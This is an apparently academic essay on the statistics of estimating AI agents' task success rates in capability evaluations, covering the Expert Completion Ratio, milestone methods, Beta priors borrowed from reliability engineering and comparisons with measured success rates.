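Agents recover from many of their errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs on desktop and web tasks. The agents corrected 725 of these without help, often within a few steps. They corrected 55% of errors on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks, and the rate for the three models tested on the desktop ranged from 46% to 66%. Smaller models seem to do worse. *ReflectPO* (2026), a paper on training agents to correct themselves, reports that the small open model Qwen3-8B recovered from only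 19% of its erroneous steps, as judged by another model.

If r is the probability that the agent recovers from a bad move, the chance of getting past a step rises from f to f + (1 − f)r. In the example with five steps at 0.3, a recovery rate of 19% raises the true success rate from 0.0024 to about 0.015, and a recovery rate of 50% raises it to 0.12. These figures only indicate the likely size of the problem, because an error in these studies is not quite the same as a continuation that makes no progress. Duan's team also counted an error as recovered once the agent had removed the immediate obstacle, whether or not it completed the task. Still, the comparison suggests that the Expert Completion Ratio underestimates good agents more than poor ones. An evaluator comparing an old model with a new one would then miss part of the improvement.

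Fan and colleagues had annotators label every step in 1,000 runs on four benchmarks as correct, neutral or incorrect. In the runs that succeeded, between 4% and 14% of the steps were incorrect, depending on the benchmark. The Expert Completion Ratio gives no credit for a successful run that contains an incorrect step.

### If the expert follows the best branch

The other doubtful assumption is that all useful continuations lead to equally good positions. The expert counts all of them but explores only what happens after the best one.

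Suppose that 5 of 10 continuations are useful at the first step. The expert picks the best, and from there the agent's success rate at the second and last step is 0.9. After any of the other four useful continuations, it would be 0.1. The estimate is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. But an agent working alone takes the best continuation one time in ten and one of the other four useful ones four times in ten, so its true success rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.13. The estimate is about three and a half times the true rate.

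Following the best branch can also shorten the run. If the expert's choices reach the goal in six steps, each with a success rate of 0.9, the estimate is 53%. But if the agent's own useful moves would typically have needed twelve such steps, its true rate is 28%.

The researchers expected the best branch to overestimate the others and preferred to err in that direction. That is reasonable for a safety evaluation, where missing a dangerous ability is usually worse than suspecting one that is not there. But the estimate errs in that direction only if the expert can tell which continuation is best. If the expert in the example picks one of the other four, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which is less than half the true rate.

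A simple way to remove this bias is to pick one of the useful continuations at random. In the example, the expert would pick the best one in a fifth of the runs and get 0.45, and pick one of the others in the remaining runs and get 0.05. The average is 0.13, the correct value.

The same holds for any number of steps. Let V(x) be the chance that the agent completes the task after continuation x. If s of the N continuations are useful and the expert picks one of these at random, the average value of V for that pick is the sum of V over the useful continuations divided by s. Multiplying this by s/N gives the same sum divided by N. Since all N continuations are ordinary samples from the model, the result equals, on average, the chance that the agent makes a useful move and then completes the task. Applying this argument at each step shows that the product of raw fractions is an unbiased estimate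 of the probability that the agent makes progress with every message until the task is complete. This probability is lower than the true success rate if the agent can recover from bad moves.

Importance sampling also requires the choice to be random, because the weight U is otherwise incorrect. Multilevel splitting picks its new starting points at random too.

Choosing the continuation at random makes the results vary more from run to run. In the example, four runs out of five give less than half the true value and the fifth gives more than three times the true value, so three runs would not be enough. Random choice also makes the expert less able to steer the agent towards rare successes. An evaluator should let the expert choose the best continuation if the main aim is to find out whether the agent can complete the task at all, but not if the aim is to estimate its success rate.

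In the original method, recoverable mistakes make the estimate too low, and following the best branch usually makes it too high. These errors may partly cancel, which could be one reason the method came closer to measured success rates than expert best-of-N did. But the size of each error depends on the task and the agent, so the estimate is not reliable as either an upper or a lower bound.

### What the experts cost

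Højmark and colleagues consider expert best-of-N far less scalable than milestones, because a person has to read several messages at every step, while a program can check whether the agent has passed a milestone. The Expert Completion Ratio needs even more reading per sample, because the expert has to judge every continuation to count the useful ones. In expert best-of-N, the expert can stop at the first useful continuation, which on easy steps is often the first one on the list.

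The team limited each run in its experiments to 30 messages. Three runs of that length with ten continuations per step require 900 judgements for one task. If each takes two minutes, that is 30 hours of work. A task of 300 steps would take 300 hours. The expert would also need to know the field well enough to recognise a useful move in, say, an attack on a corporate network. More samples per step would make the estimates more precise and help the expert get past hard steps, but the hours of work would rise in proportion.

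Better tools could reduce the time each judgement takes. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) say in *Annotrace* that researchers who study why agents fail still begin by labelling runs by hand, and that each team builds its own tool for this and then throws it away. Huang's team built a general tool in which a language model proposes labels and answers the same questions as the human annotator. In one test, two models that labelled the same runs agreed 91% of the time, but they may share the same mistakes, so their agreement does not show that either is right.

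### How much depends on the expert

Human experts disagree about agents' steps fairly often. In the study by Fan and colleagues, two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77. These experts could consult official solutions and labels from three language models. When a separate group relabelled 100 of the runs without the models' labels, it agreed with the original labels on 84% of the steps.

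Disagreements between experts partly cancel when they go both ways, but one expert may be consistently stricter than another. If a second expert counts one fewer useful continuation at every step of the six-step task above, the product of the raw fractions falls from 0.43 to 0.20. On a 30-step task, an expert who finds 9 out of 10 continuations useful at each step would estimate a 4.2% chance of success, while one who finds 8 out of 10 useful would estimate 0.12%.

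Occasional mistakes by the expert also affect easy and hard steps differently. If the expert misjudges 5% of continuations at random, a step at which every continuation is useful will appear to have a 95% success rate, and thirty such steps will reduce the estimate to about a fifth of what it should be. At a hard step where only 1% of continuations are useful, the expert will count about 6% as useful, because 5% of the useless ones are wrongly accepted. This overestimate at hard steps is the more serious problem when estimating rare successes. The mistake may be noticed if the expert continues from a useless message and the run then fails, but not if the ten samples also include a useful message and the expert continues from that one.

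Much of the disagreement is likely to be about moves that are neither useful nor harmful, such as listing the files in a folder again. Fan and colleagues gave their annotators a separate label for these and found that they were the hardest for language models to judge. In the Expert Completion Ratio, the expert has to count them as progress or as failure, and either choice can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose that at each step of a five-step task, 30% of the agent's messages move it forward, 60% change nothing and 10% ruin the run. If the agent can keep trying after a neutral message, it passes each step with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and completes the task with probability 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24. An expert who counts neutral messages as failures will estimate 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024, and one who counts them as progress will estimate 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

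An expert also has to judge a message before seeing what comes of it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, measured how much this matters for language models. They took actions from successful runs of simulated household tasks, such as putting a heated mug on a table, and asked six models whether each action had helped. One model, JEV, gave an average score of 0.41 when it saw only the run up to that action and 0.59 when it saw the whole run. The other five also gave higher scores when they saw the whole run. Part of the rise may come from seeing that the run succeeded. But if human experts also find it hard to recognise a useful move before its benefit appears, the estimate will be too low.

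The models were even worse at choosing the next action, which the expert does after counting. When the agent stood at the table with a mug it had not yet heated, or was in a similar position, JEV gave 64% of its probability to putting the object down and only 15% to the step that had to come first. It completed 43% of the tasks when it chose every action itself. A model in the expert's role might therefore count reasonably well and still choose the wrong branch.

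That matters if evaluators hope to replace the expert with a language model. The paper that introduced the Expert Completion Ratio advised against letting a model grade tasks it cannot reliably do itself, and the best of the 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested matched the human labels on 82% of steps. The models also tended to call too many steps correct, which would raise the estimate. Liu and colleagues' results are somewhat more encouraging. JEV judged actions much better than it chose them, as long as it could see the rest of the run and was asked whether each action helped. With the whole run in view, it gave an average score of 0.66 to actions that achieved a subgoal and 0.30 to actions that changed nothing. When it was asked whether the task would succeed, the scores were 0.63 and 0.58.

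An evaluator could give the judge some of this hindsight by letting the agent write a few more messages after each of the ten continuations before the judge counts the useful ones. With five more messages each, the agent would produce six times as much text at every step. The judge would also see the agent recover from some mistakes, and could count a continuation as useful if the agent soon corrected it.

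## How much does the Beta prior decide when each step has only ten samples?

Højmark and colleagues used a uniform prior (α = β = 1) for each milestone but a much weaker one (α = β = 1/50) for each step of the Expert Completion Ratio. The choice of prior makes little difference with a hundred tests at each of two or three milestones, but with ten samples at each of eight or twenty steps, switching from the weaker prior to the uniform one can change the estimate from near-certain success to probable failure.

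A common third choice is the Jeffreys prior, α = β = 1/2. Wilson and Fronczyk (2016) explain in *Bayesian Reliability* that a Jeffreys prior does not depend on how the analyst expresses the unknown quantity, so someone who works with the odds of success starts from the same beliefs as someone who works with the success rate. They add that Jeffreys priors do not always perform well.

### A small pull at every step

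Walter, Aslett and Coolen (2016), in *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors*, write the posterior mean as a weighted average:

posterior mean = n₀/(n₀ + n) × prior mean + n/(n₀ + n) × observed fraction

Here n is the number of tests and n₀ = α + β, which acts like a number of earlier tests. The uniform prior, the Jeffreys prior and the 1/50 prior all have a mean of 1/2, so they differ only in n₀. The uniform prior has n₀ = 2, so with ten real tests its weight is 2/12, and it moves the estimate one sixth of the way from the observed fraction towards 1/2. A step with ten useful continuations out of ten therefore gets 11/12 instead of 1.

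| | Uniform (α = β = 1) | Jeffreys (α = β = 1/2) | α = β = 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined tests, α + β | 2 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Mean after 10 of 10 | 0.917 | 0.955 | 0.998 |
| Product of eight such steps | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.984 |
| Product of twenty such steps | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Mean after 0 of 10 | 0.083 | 0.045 | 0.002 |

Under the uniform prior, an agent that made no useless move in 80 samples, ten at each of 8 steps, has an estimated 50% chance of completing the task. For an agent that made none in 200 samples, ten at each of 20 steps, the estimate is 18%. These figures come from the formula, not from an experiment.

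Højmark and colleagues report an Expert Completion Ratio of 0.984 for a task called "double then double", in which the agent has to submit the number 1, double it, submit the result and so on through eight milestones. The agent completed 96% of ordinary runs. The ratio matches (10.02/10.04)⁸, so the expert almost certainly found all ten continuations useful at each of the eight steps. If so, the shortfall of 0.016 from 1 comes entirely from the prior. With a uniform prior, the same judgements would have given 0.50.

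The match also confirms that the prior is α = β = 1/50. Some online copies print it as 150 because the fraction bar has dropped out. With 150 imagined successes and 150 imagined failures, a step that succeeded in all ten samples would have a mean of 160/310, or 52%, and a task with eight such steps would have an estimated 0.5% chance of completion.

The researchers chose 1/50 to limit the prior's influence, and the choice also affects estimates from imperfect records. In the earlier six-step example, the estimate is 0.428 with this prior, 0.343 with the Jeffreys prior and 0.281 with the uniform prior.

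### How much a perfect record proves

We can work out how far the estimate of 50% is from the evidence. If the success rate at step i is pᵢ, all ten samples at that step are useful with probability pᵢ¹⁰. Across all the steps, the probability of a perfect record is

p₁¹⁰ × p₂¹⁰ × … × pₖ¹⁰ = p¹⁰

where p is the product of the step success rates. The number of steps drops out, and so does the way the difficulty is spread over them. If the samples are independent, a perfect record with ten samples per step is exactly as strong evidence about p as ten complete runs that all succeed.

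If p were 50%, a perfect record would turn up about once in a thousand evaluations. The uniform prior gives 18% for a task of twenty steps, and if p were that low, a perfect record would turn up less than once in 25 million evaluations. The estimate is this low because the priors add an imagined failure at every step, twenty in all.

The uniform prior also lowers the upper bound. When all ten samples succeed at every step, the 97.5% credible bound is 73% for eight steps and 33% for twenty. In the doubling task, the bound would have excluded the measured success rate of 96%. Underestimating the agent's success rate is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety evaluation.

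The error also builds up when the records include some failures. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 95% at each of twenty steps, so it completes 36% of its runs. Over many repeated evaluations with ten samples per step, the estimate would average 6.9% with the uniform prior, 15% with the Jeffreys prior and 35% with the 1/50 prior.

More samples would fix this, but the number needed per step grows with the number of steps. With a uniform prior, an evaluator needs 155 samples at each of eight steps, or 389 at each of twenty, before a perfect record gives an estimate of 95%. That is feasible when a computer tests a short milestone, but not when an expert has to read a message for every sample.

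Even with the hundred tests per milestone that Højmark's team ran, the prior noticeably lowers the estimate. If the agent passes every test at eight milestones, the uniform prior gives a mean of (101/102)⁸, or 92.4%, and an upper bound of 96.6%. The team reports the same upper bound for the milestone method on the doubling task but gives the mean as 95.2%. That mean is probably a mistake, because eight uniform priors with a hundred tests each cannot give a mean above 92.4%.

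### The same priors after ten failures

When fewer than half of a milestone's tests succeed, all three priors raise the estimate instead of lowering it. If a milestone fails all ten tests, the factor it contributes to the whole-task estimate is 42 times as large under the uniform prior as under the 1/50 prior.

The 1/50 prior does almost no harm at steps that are nearly perfect, but after failures it leads to far too much confidence. After ten failures, its 97.5% credible bound is only 2%, compared with 22% for the Jeffreys prior and 28% for the uniform prior. But an agent with a 10% success rate would fail ten tests in a row 35% of the time. Half of the posterior lies below 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is far more certainty than ten tests can support.

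A Beta prior with α = β = 1/50 puts 91% of its probability on success rates below 1% or above 99%. An evaluator who uses it is in effect assuming that nearly every step works either almost always or almost never, and that a few samples will reveal which. After ten successes in ten samples, the posterior puts 97.5% of its probability on success rates above 98%. But a step that fails 5% of the time still has a 60% chance of succeeding in all ten samples.

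In the Expert Completion Ratio, the posterior after ten failures never enters the product, because the run ends and counts as zero when the expert finds nothing useful. That posterior becomes a problem if an evaluator uses the 1/50 prior in the milestone method, where it can enter the product because the test can continue from a golden solution after the agent fails to reach a milestone by itself.

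### What the step priors imply about the whole task

Putting a prior on each step's success rate also implies a prior for the whole task. A uniform prior has a mean of 1/2, so for a task with k independent steps, the implied prior has a mean of 2⁻ᵏ, or about 1 in 1,000 for ten steps.

The whole distribution follows from a short argument. If u is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that −ln u exceeds x is the probability that u is below e⁻ˣ, which is e⁻ˣ. So −ln u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so for the whole task −ln p is the sum of k independent exponential quantities. That sum follows the distribution called Gamma(k, 1). The probability that the task's success rate exceeds some value c is then

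P(p > c) = 1 − c × [1 + L + L²/2! + … + Lᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)!], where L = ln(1/c)

For c = 1%, L is 4.605. With ten steps, the bracket is 98.0, so the prior gives only about a 2% chance that the task success rate is above 1%.

| Steps, each with a uniform prior | Mean for the whole task | Median | Probability that the rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 2 | 25% | 19% | 94% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.9% | 49% |
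| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 2% |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 1 in 350 million | 1 in 10 million |

Reliability engineers have known about this effect for decades. A series system fails as soon as any one of its parts fails, and its reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities. Wilson and Fronczyk plot the system-level prior that results from uniform priors on three parts. They call it somewhat pessimistic and note, citing a 1972 paper by J. Parker, that the pessimism grows with the number of parts.

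Evaluators of AI agents often choose how many steps to divide a task into, and with Beta priors on each step, that choice can change the estimate. If one evaluator divides a task into two milestones, another divides it into ten, and the agent passes all ten tests at every milestone, uniform priors give an estimate of 84% with two milestones and 42% with ten. The difference comes entirely from the priors, because a perfect record has probability p¹⁰ in both cases, where p is the agent's chance of completing the whole task. A third evaluator who runs the whole task ten times, sees ten successes and puts a uniform prior on p gets 92%.

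Any prior with a mean of 1/2 at each step gives a mean of 2⁻ᵏ for a task with k steps, so switching to a weaker prior of this kind, such as the Jeffreys prior or the 1/50 prior, does not make the starting point neutral. With ten steps, the 1/50 priors put less than 0.3% of their probability on a task-level success rate above 1%, compared with 2% for uniform priors. The 1/50 priors distort the estimate less only because each counts as a twenty-fifth of a test, so a few successes outweigh it.

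Philipson (2008), in *The "Bayesian Anomaly" and Its Practical Mitigation*, describes a related problem with space launch vehicles. Analysts can update the prior for each part with test results and then combine the parts, or they can combine the priors first and update the combined prior with results for the whole vehicle. The two methods give different failure probabilities from the same priors. Some difference is reasonable if the results for the parts also show where a failure happened. But nothing failed in the ten-milestone example, so the gap between 42% and 92% comes only from whether the evaluator put the neutral prior on each milestone or on the whole task.

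### Priors that keep the task-level prior uniform

An evaluator can avoid this by working in the opposite direction, choosing a prior for the whole task and deriving the step priors from it. Beta distributions make this possible through an identity. If two independent quantities follow Beta(a, b) and Beta(a + b, c), their product follows

Beta(a, b) × Beta(a + b, c) = Beta(a, b + c)

The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b), and the mean of Beta(a + b, c) is (a + b)/(a + b + c). Multiplying them cancels a + b and gives a/(a + b + c), which is the mean of Beta(a, b + c). The average of the m-th power of a Beta(a, b) quantity is the product of (a + j)/(a + b + j) for j from 0 to m − 1, and a + b + j cancels in each factor in the same way. All the moments of the product of the two quantities therefore match those of Beta(a, b + c), and the moments of a quantity between 0 and 1 determine its distribution.

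For a task with k steps, the evaluator can give the last step the prior Beta(1, 1/k), the step before it Beta(1 + 1/k, 1/k), the one before that Beta(1 + 2/k, 1/k), and so on back to the first step, which gets Beta(2 − 1/k, 1/k). Each use of the identity adds 1/k to the second parameter of the product, so the product over all k steps is Beta(1, 1), the uniform distribution.

These numbers can be interpreted as two imagined runs of the whole task, one that succeeds and one that fails, with the failure divided equally among the k steps. The first step has two attempts, of which 1/k fails. The last step has 1 + 1/k attempts, of which one succeeds and 1/k fails. With a uniform prior on every step, the evaluator instead imagines one full failure at each step, however many steps there are.

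If all ten samples succeed at every step, the first parameter of each prior increases by 10. The identity still applies, so the product is Beta(11, 1), with a mean of 11/12. The result is the same whether the task is divided into two, eight or twenty steps, and it matches the result of ten successful complete runs under a uniform prior on the task.

The next table compares the estimates for an eight-step task in which every step has the same record. The last column uses the priors that keep the task-level prior uniform.

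| Useful out of 10 at each step | Raw fractions | Uniform on each step | Jeffreys | α = β = 1/50 | Uniform on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 | 0.0092 |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

Uniform priors on each step lower the estimate for a good agent and raise it for a poor one, which shrinks the estimated difference between them. Step priors derived from a uniform prior on task success remove most of the error for good agents but raise the estimates for poor ones further. On a task of eight steps, if one in ten continuations is useful at every step, the derived priors give an estimate 370 times the product of the raw fractions. This is because their means are between 89% and 94%, and ten samples with a single success do not fully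 outweigh them.

The method also gives different estimates for steps with identical results, because the prior depends on the step's position. On an eight-step task, ten failures in ten tests give a posterior mean of 15.6% at the first step and 9.0% at the last. For nine successes in ten tests, the difference is small, with means of 90.6% and 89.9%. Reversing the order of the priors would swap these values while keeping the task-level prior uniform, and the data give no reason to prefer either order.

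A uniform prior on the task puts 99% of its probability on success rates above 1%, which few evaluators would believe about a dangerous task that no agent has yet completed. The same construction works for any other Beta prior. To get Beta(A, B) for the task, the evaluator gives the last step a Beta(A, B/k) prior and adds B/k to the first parameter for each earlier step. The evaluator could base A and B on results from similar tasks.

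### Giving every step the same prior

Engineers looked for such priors long before anyone evaluated AI agents. Halverson (1973), in *Selection of Prior Distributions for Bayesian Reliability Assessment*, a report for the US Air Force, wanted priors on the parts that would make the prior for the system uniform. He settled for matching the mean and the average of the square, which for a uniform distribution are 1/2 and 1/3. For two parts in series, his equations reduce to

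β₁ + β₂ = 1 − (α₁ − 1)(α₂ − 1)/2

If neither α is below 1, the two β values add up to at most 1. The priors for the two parts then contain at most one imagined failure in total, whereas two uniform priors contain two. Halverson had hoped to avoid β values below 1 by giving the parts different priors, but the equation shows that this can work only if one α is below 1 instead.

He saw this as a defect because he treated the uniform prior as zero successes and zero failures. A β of 0.5 then meant minus half a failure, and he objected that a part cannot have more successes than tests. But a prior is not a test record, and a Beta distribution only requires α and β to be greater than zero. When two parts have one failure between them, it is sensible to assign half to each.

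Because different priors brought no advantage, Halverson recommended giving both parts the same one. For two parts, his conditions give about Beta(1.19, 0.49). Applying the same conditions to ten identical steps gives about Beta(1.36, 0.10). If all ten samples succeed at every step, the estimate is then 91.8%, almost the same as the exact 11/12 (91.7%). This prior would be practical for an evaluator who wants to treat all steps alike and can accept a task-level prior that is only approximately uniform.

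Zoh, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *The negative log-gamma prior distribution for Bayesian assessment of system reliability*, propose a prior that achieves both aims exactly. They use a Gamma distribution for −ln θ, where θ is the success rate of a part, instead of a Beta distribution for θ. The sum of independent Gamma variables with the same scale also follows a Gamma distribution. If −ln θ follows Gamma(1/k, 1) at each of k steps, then −ln p follows Gamma(1, 1) for the whole task, so p is uniform. All the steps have the same prior, and the analyst can start from any negative log-gamma prior for the system and divide it among the parts. They applied the method to the reliability of a missile.

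This prior makes the calculation less convenient. A success multiplies the density by θ, which only changes the scale of the Gamma distribution. After ten successes in ten tests, the posterior for −ln θ is Gamma(1/k, 11), where 11 is the rate, and multiplying the success probabilities of k such steps again gives a mean of 11/12. A failure multiplies the density by 1 − θ. The posterior is then no longer a single Gamma distribution, so the analyst has to compute it numerically.

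An earlier thesis, Zoh (2012), *Using the negative log-gamma distribution for Bayesian system reliability assessment*, gives another reason to be careful with priors meant to express ignorance. Engineers often model how each part's reliability changes with age and put very broad priors on the trend's parameters. Zoh warns that these priors can have unintended consequences when engineers extrapolate the reliability of the parts and the system. Zoh instead shows how to set the negative log-gamma prior from experts' estimates of its quantiles, the values below which they expect the reliability to lie with given probabilities.

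### Choosing a prior for a small sample

*Bayesian Statistics* (Botts, 2024), a review for reliability engineers, finds no consistent choice of prior for component reliability and cites studies that used Beta(3, 1), Beta(7.2, 0.8) and Beta(27.3, 0.5). If an agent succeeds at a step in five of ten tests, these priors give posterior means of 57%, 68% and 85%. For a task with eight such steps, multiplying the means gives a completion chance of 1.1%, 4.5% or 28%, while the raw fractions give 0.4%. Such priors may suit a mature component that has worked reliably for years, but an evaluator would need comparable evidence to use them for an agent.

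Willits (1994), in *Point and Interval Estimation of Series System Reliability Using Small Data Sets*, tested how much a wrong prior worsens reliability estimates. The Air Force needed the probability that a bomber, its missile and the warhead would all work, which it modelled as a chain of up to ten parts. After budget cuts, it expected fewer than ten test results for some new weapons. Willits simulated 32 series systems with five or ten parts, four or ten tests of each part, and true reliabilities between 90% and 99.9%. He concluded that Bayesian estimates are better if the analyst is confident that the prior mean for every part is within 20% of the truth. Otherwise, he recommended multiplying the parts' observed success rates and reporting a classical confidence limit with the result.

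A prior mean of 1/2 is far outside that margin for a step where an agent succeeds 95% of the time. But Willits's threshold does not carry over directly, because his priors counted as roughly ten to 25 earlier tests, while the uniform prior counts as two and the 1/50 prior as almost none. A poor prior mean does less harm when the prior has little weight, although the effect still multiplies over a long task.

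Results from complete runs can offset some of the prior's effect. Wilson and Fronczyk give an invented example of a three-part system whose parts pass 8 of 10, 7 of 9 and 3 of 4 tests, while the complete system passes 10 of 12. They combine the part and system results by using the product of the three reliabilities as the success rate for the system tests. With uniform priors on the parts, this calculation gives a mean system reliability of 36% from the part tests alone and 60% once the system tests are included. With priors on the parts that make the system-level prior uniform, the means are 47% and 66%. The twelve system tests narrow the gap between the two choices of prior from about 11 percentage points to about 6, but don't remove it.

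The raw estimates in this example also differ, at 47% from the parts and 83% from the system tests. Before averaging the two, an evaluator who finds such a gap with an agent should check whether the prepared states were harder than the ones the agent reached itself.

Botts describes a simple way to combine the two kinds of result by computer. The analyst draws a product of the parts' rates, as in the milestone method, and uses it to simulate the tests of the complete system. The analyst keeps the product only if the simulated number of successes equals the observed number. After many repetitions, the kept products are a sample from the combined posterior. Botts argues that this makes special priors such as the negative log-gamma unnecessary. They are unnecessary for the computation, but the method still starts from whatever priors the analyst has chosen, and uniform priors on the parts remain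 as pessimistic as before.

There may be no prior that also gives the best classical bounds. Fertig (1972), in *Bayesian Prior Distributions for Systems with Exponential Failure-time Data*, studied series systems whose parts fail at a constant rate and proved that, without earlier data, no priors on the parts fixed before testing can reproduce the most accurate unbiased confidence bounds. The proof concerns lifetimes rather than counts of successes and failures, so it does not settle the question for agents, but it gives no reason to expect that some choice of α and β will turn a credible bound into a confidence limit.

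Walter and colleagues are more concerned that a single prior can hide a conflict with the data. In their example, an engineer expects 75% of parts to work and gives this belief the weight of eight tests. If 12 of 16 parts then work, the posterior mean is 75%. If none work, it is 25%. The posterior is equally narrow in both cases, even though the second result contradicts what the engineer expected. They propose updating a set of Beta priors with a range of means and weights. If the data contradict the priors, the posterior means spread out and the engineer can see the conflict.

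A simple version of this would suit agent evaluation. The evaluator could calculate the estimate for every symmetric prior from α = β = 1/50 to α = β = 1 and publish the range. If an agent succeeds in every sample of all eight steps, the range is 50% to 98% with ten samples per step and 92% to 99.8% with a hundred.

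## How close did the estimates come to measured success rates?

Only one published experiment seems to have compared these estimates with success rates from complete runs. In 2024, Højmark and colleagues gave ten tasks to agents built on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Five of the tasks have two milestones, and the rest have up to eight. The researchers adapted four tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general AI assistants. In one of these, the agent has to calculate how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to cover the distance to the Moon, and in another it has to work out who failed to give a present at a Secret Santa exchange. The other tasks include repairing a program and following a trail of puzzles through a series of folders. The team chose tasks in which each part needs the result of the part before, which is an assumption of the milestone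 method.

For each task, the researchers made 100 complete runs, 100 tests at each milestone and three runs with each expert method. They graded the complete runs in two ways:

- Under idealised grading, a run succeeds only if the agent submits the right answer for every milestone in the set order and the final answer is also right.
- Under outcome-based grading, a run succeeds if the final answer is right, whatever the agent did on the way.

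Both gradings use the same 100 runs, so the outcome-based rate cannot be the lower of the two. The table lists the tasks by outcome-based success rate, with the milestone method's 97.5% upper bound in brackets. GPT-3.5 Turbo ran the agent script, marathon, debugging and doubling tasks, and GPT-4o ran the other six.

| Task | Milestones | Measured, idealised | Measured, outcome-based | Milestone estimate (bound) | Expert Completion Ratio | Expert best-of-N |
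|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 1% | 3% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 20% | 25% | 17.6% (23.2%) | 8.2% | 0.0% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 27% | 29% | 24.8% (32.8%) | 36.6% | 1.7% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 30% | 40% | 36.4% (45.2%) | 29.8% | 5.0% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 38% | 48% | 31.7% (39.8%) | 36.4% | 1.7% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 72% | 76% | 66.6% (75.3%) | 64.8% | 13.8% |
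| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 46% | 79% | 39.2% (47.7%) | 36.7% | 0.4% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 58% | 91% | 55.6% (64.9%) | 23.9% | 0.2% |
| Food sales | 2 | 73% | 95% | 76.9% (84.4%) | 69.6% | 5.5% |
| Double then double | 8 | 96% | 96% | 95.2% (96.6%) | 98.4% | 0.4% |

The paper on the experiment leaves out the Expert Completion Ratio, and the figures for it come from an online post by the same team. The post and the paper give the same results for expert best-of-N, but the post describes ten sampled continuations per step and the paper describes 16. One number is probably a mistake, because two separate sets of runs would be unlikely to agree to three decimal places on all ten tasks. The discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusions, because a top-ranked message contributes a factor of 1/2 with either number.

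The next table gives the average distance between the estimates and the measured rates, in percentage points. The last row gives the average distance for a guess of 50% on every task.

| Method | Error against idealised grading | Error against outcome-based grading |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones | 4 | 14 |
| Expert Completion Ratio | 8 | 20 |
| Expert best-of-N | 43 | 55 |
| Guessing 50% every time | 24 | 29 |

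Replacing the doubling task's milestone mean, which is probably a mistake, with 92.4% would not change the rounded averages.

### If a run must pass every milestone

Nine of the ten measured success rates fell inside the milestone method's interval under idealised grading. The exception was the agent script task, which had seven poor starting states.

An average error of 4 points is about as small as this experiment could have shown. A success rate of 50% measured on 100 runs has a standard error of 5 points, and most of the milestone estimates are about as uncertain. Even if the milestone method were exactly right on average, chance alone would produce a typical gap of about 4 points. The estimates were 1.7 points too low on average, which could also be due to chance. The intervals account only for uncertainty in the estimates, not in the measured rates, so even a perfect method's intervals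 would probably have missed one or two of the ten measured rates.

This is good evidence that multiplying milestone rates works when the method's assumptions hold. But idealised grading makes the main assumption true by definition, because it counts a run that reaches the answer by another route as a failure. The experiment therefore tested whether the agent does as well from resampled starting states as in a continuous run, but not whether the milestones cover all the ways to complete the task.

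### If only the final answer counts

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually care whether the agent gets the result. Under outcome-based grading, seven of the ten measured rates were above the interval. The milestone estimate was too low on every task, including those where the measured rate was inside the interval.

Some of these misses are small. On the marathon task, the agent succeeded in 25% of runs and the upper bound was 23.2%. On the Collatz task, it succeeded in 76% and the upper bound was 75.3%. If the true success rate on either task equaled its upper bound, 100 runs would give a result at least this high more than a third of the time. For the Secret Santa task, this would happen about 6% of the time, and for each of the other four tasks, less than 1% of the time.

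The bias does not depend on how we treat these close cases. Across the 1,000 complete runs, the agents gave the right final answer 582 times but met the idealised standard only 461 times. The milestone method is not designed to count the other 121 successes, about a fifth of all successes. They account for 12 of the 14 points by which the estimates fell short. More than half of them came from the scavenger hunt and the freon task, with 33 each.

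Percentage points also make the error on rare successes look smaller than it is. On the agent script task, the milestone estimate was off by only 3 points, but the measured rate was about 30 times the estimate. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that would show this. They multiply the success rates from prepared states, divide the product by the success rate on complete runs, and take the natural logarithm. Zero means the two agree, and a negative result means the agent did better on complete runs than the product predicts. Against outcome-based grading, the freon task scores −0.5 and the agent script task −3.4.

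This measure has its own weakness when successes are rare. With three successes in 100 runs, their first-order formula gives the logarithm a standard error of almost 0.6, or a factor of about 1.8 in either direction, even before counting the uncertainty in the milestones. With one success in 100 runs, the factor is 2.7.

### Why the milestone estimates were too low

The researchers describe several ways an agent can complete a task without earning credit at every milestone. They do not report how many of the 121 runs involved each one.

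An agent may pass the milestones in a different order. In a task from Phuong and colleagues, the agent has to build a web product. It signs up for an online service and then installs Flask, a package for building websites, but it could just as well install Flask first. A bug-fixing task in the public collection from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has the same problem.

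Suppose a program has three independent bugs, and the agent picks one of the remaining bugs at random each time and fixes it with probability 90%. It repairs the whole program in 0.9³, or 73%, of its runs. If the milestones are fixing the bugs in one particular order, the agent passes them with probabilities of 0.9/3, 0.9/2 and 0.9, and multiplying these gives an estimate of only 12%. An evaluator could tell the agent which bug to fix next, but that would change the task, because finding the bugs may be the hard part.

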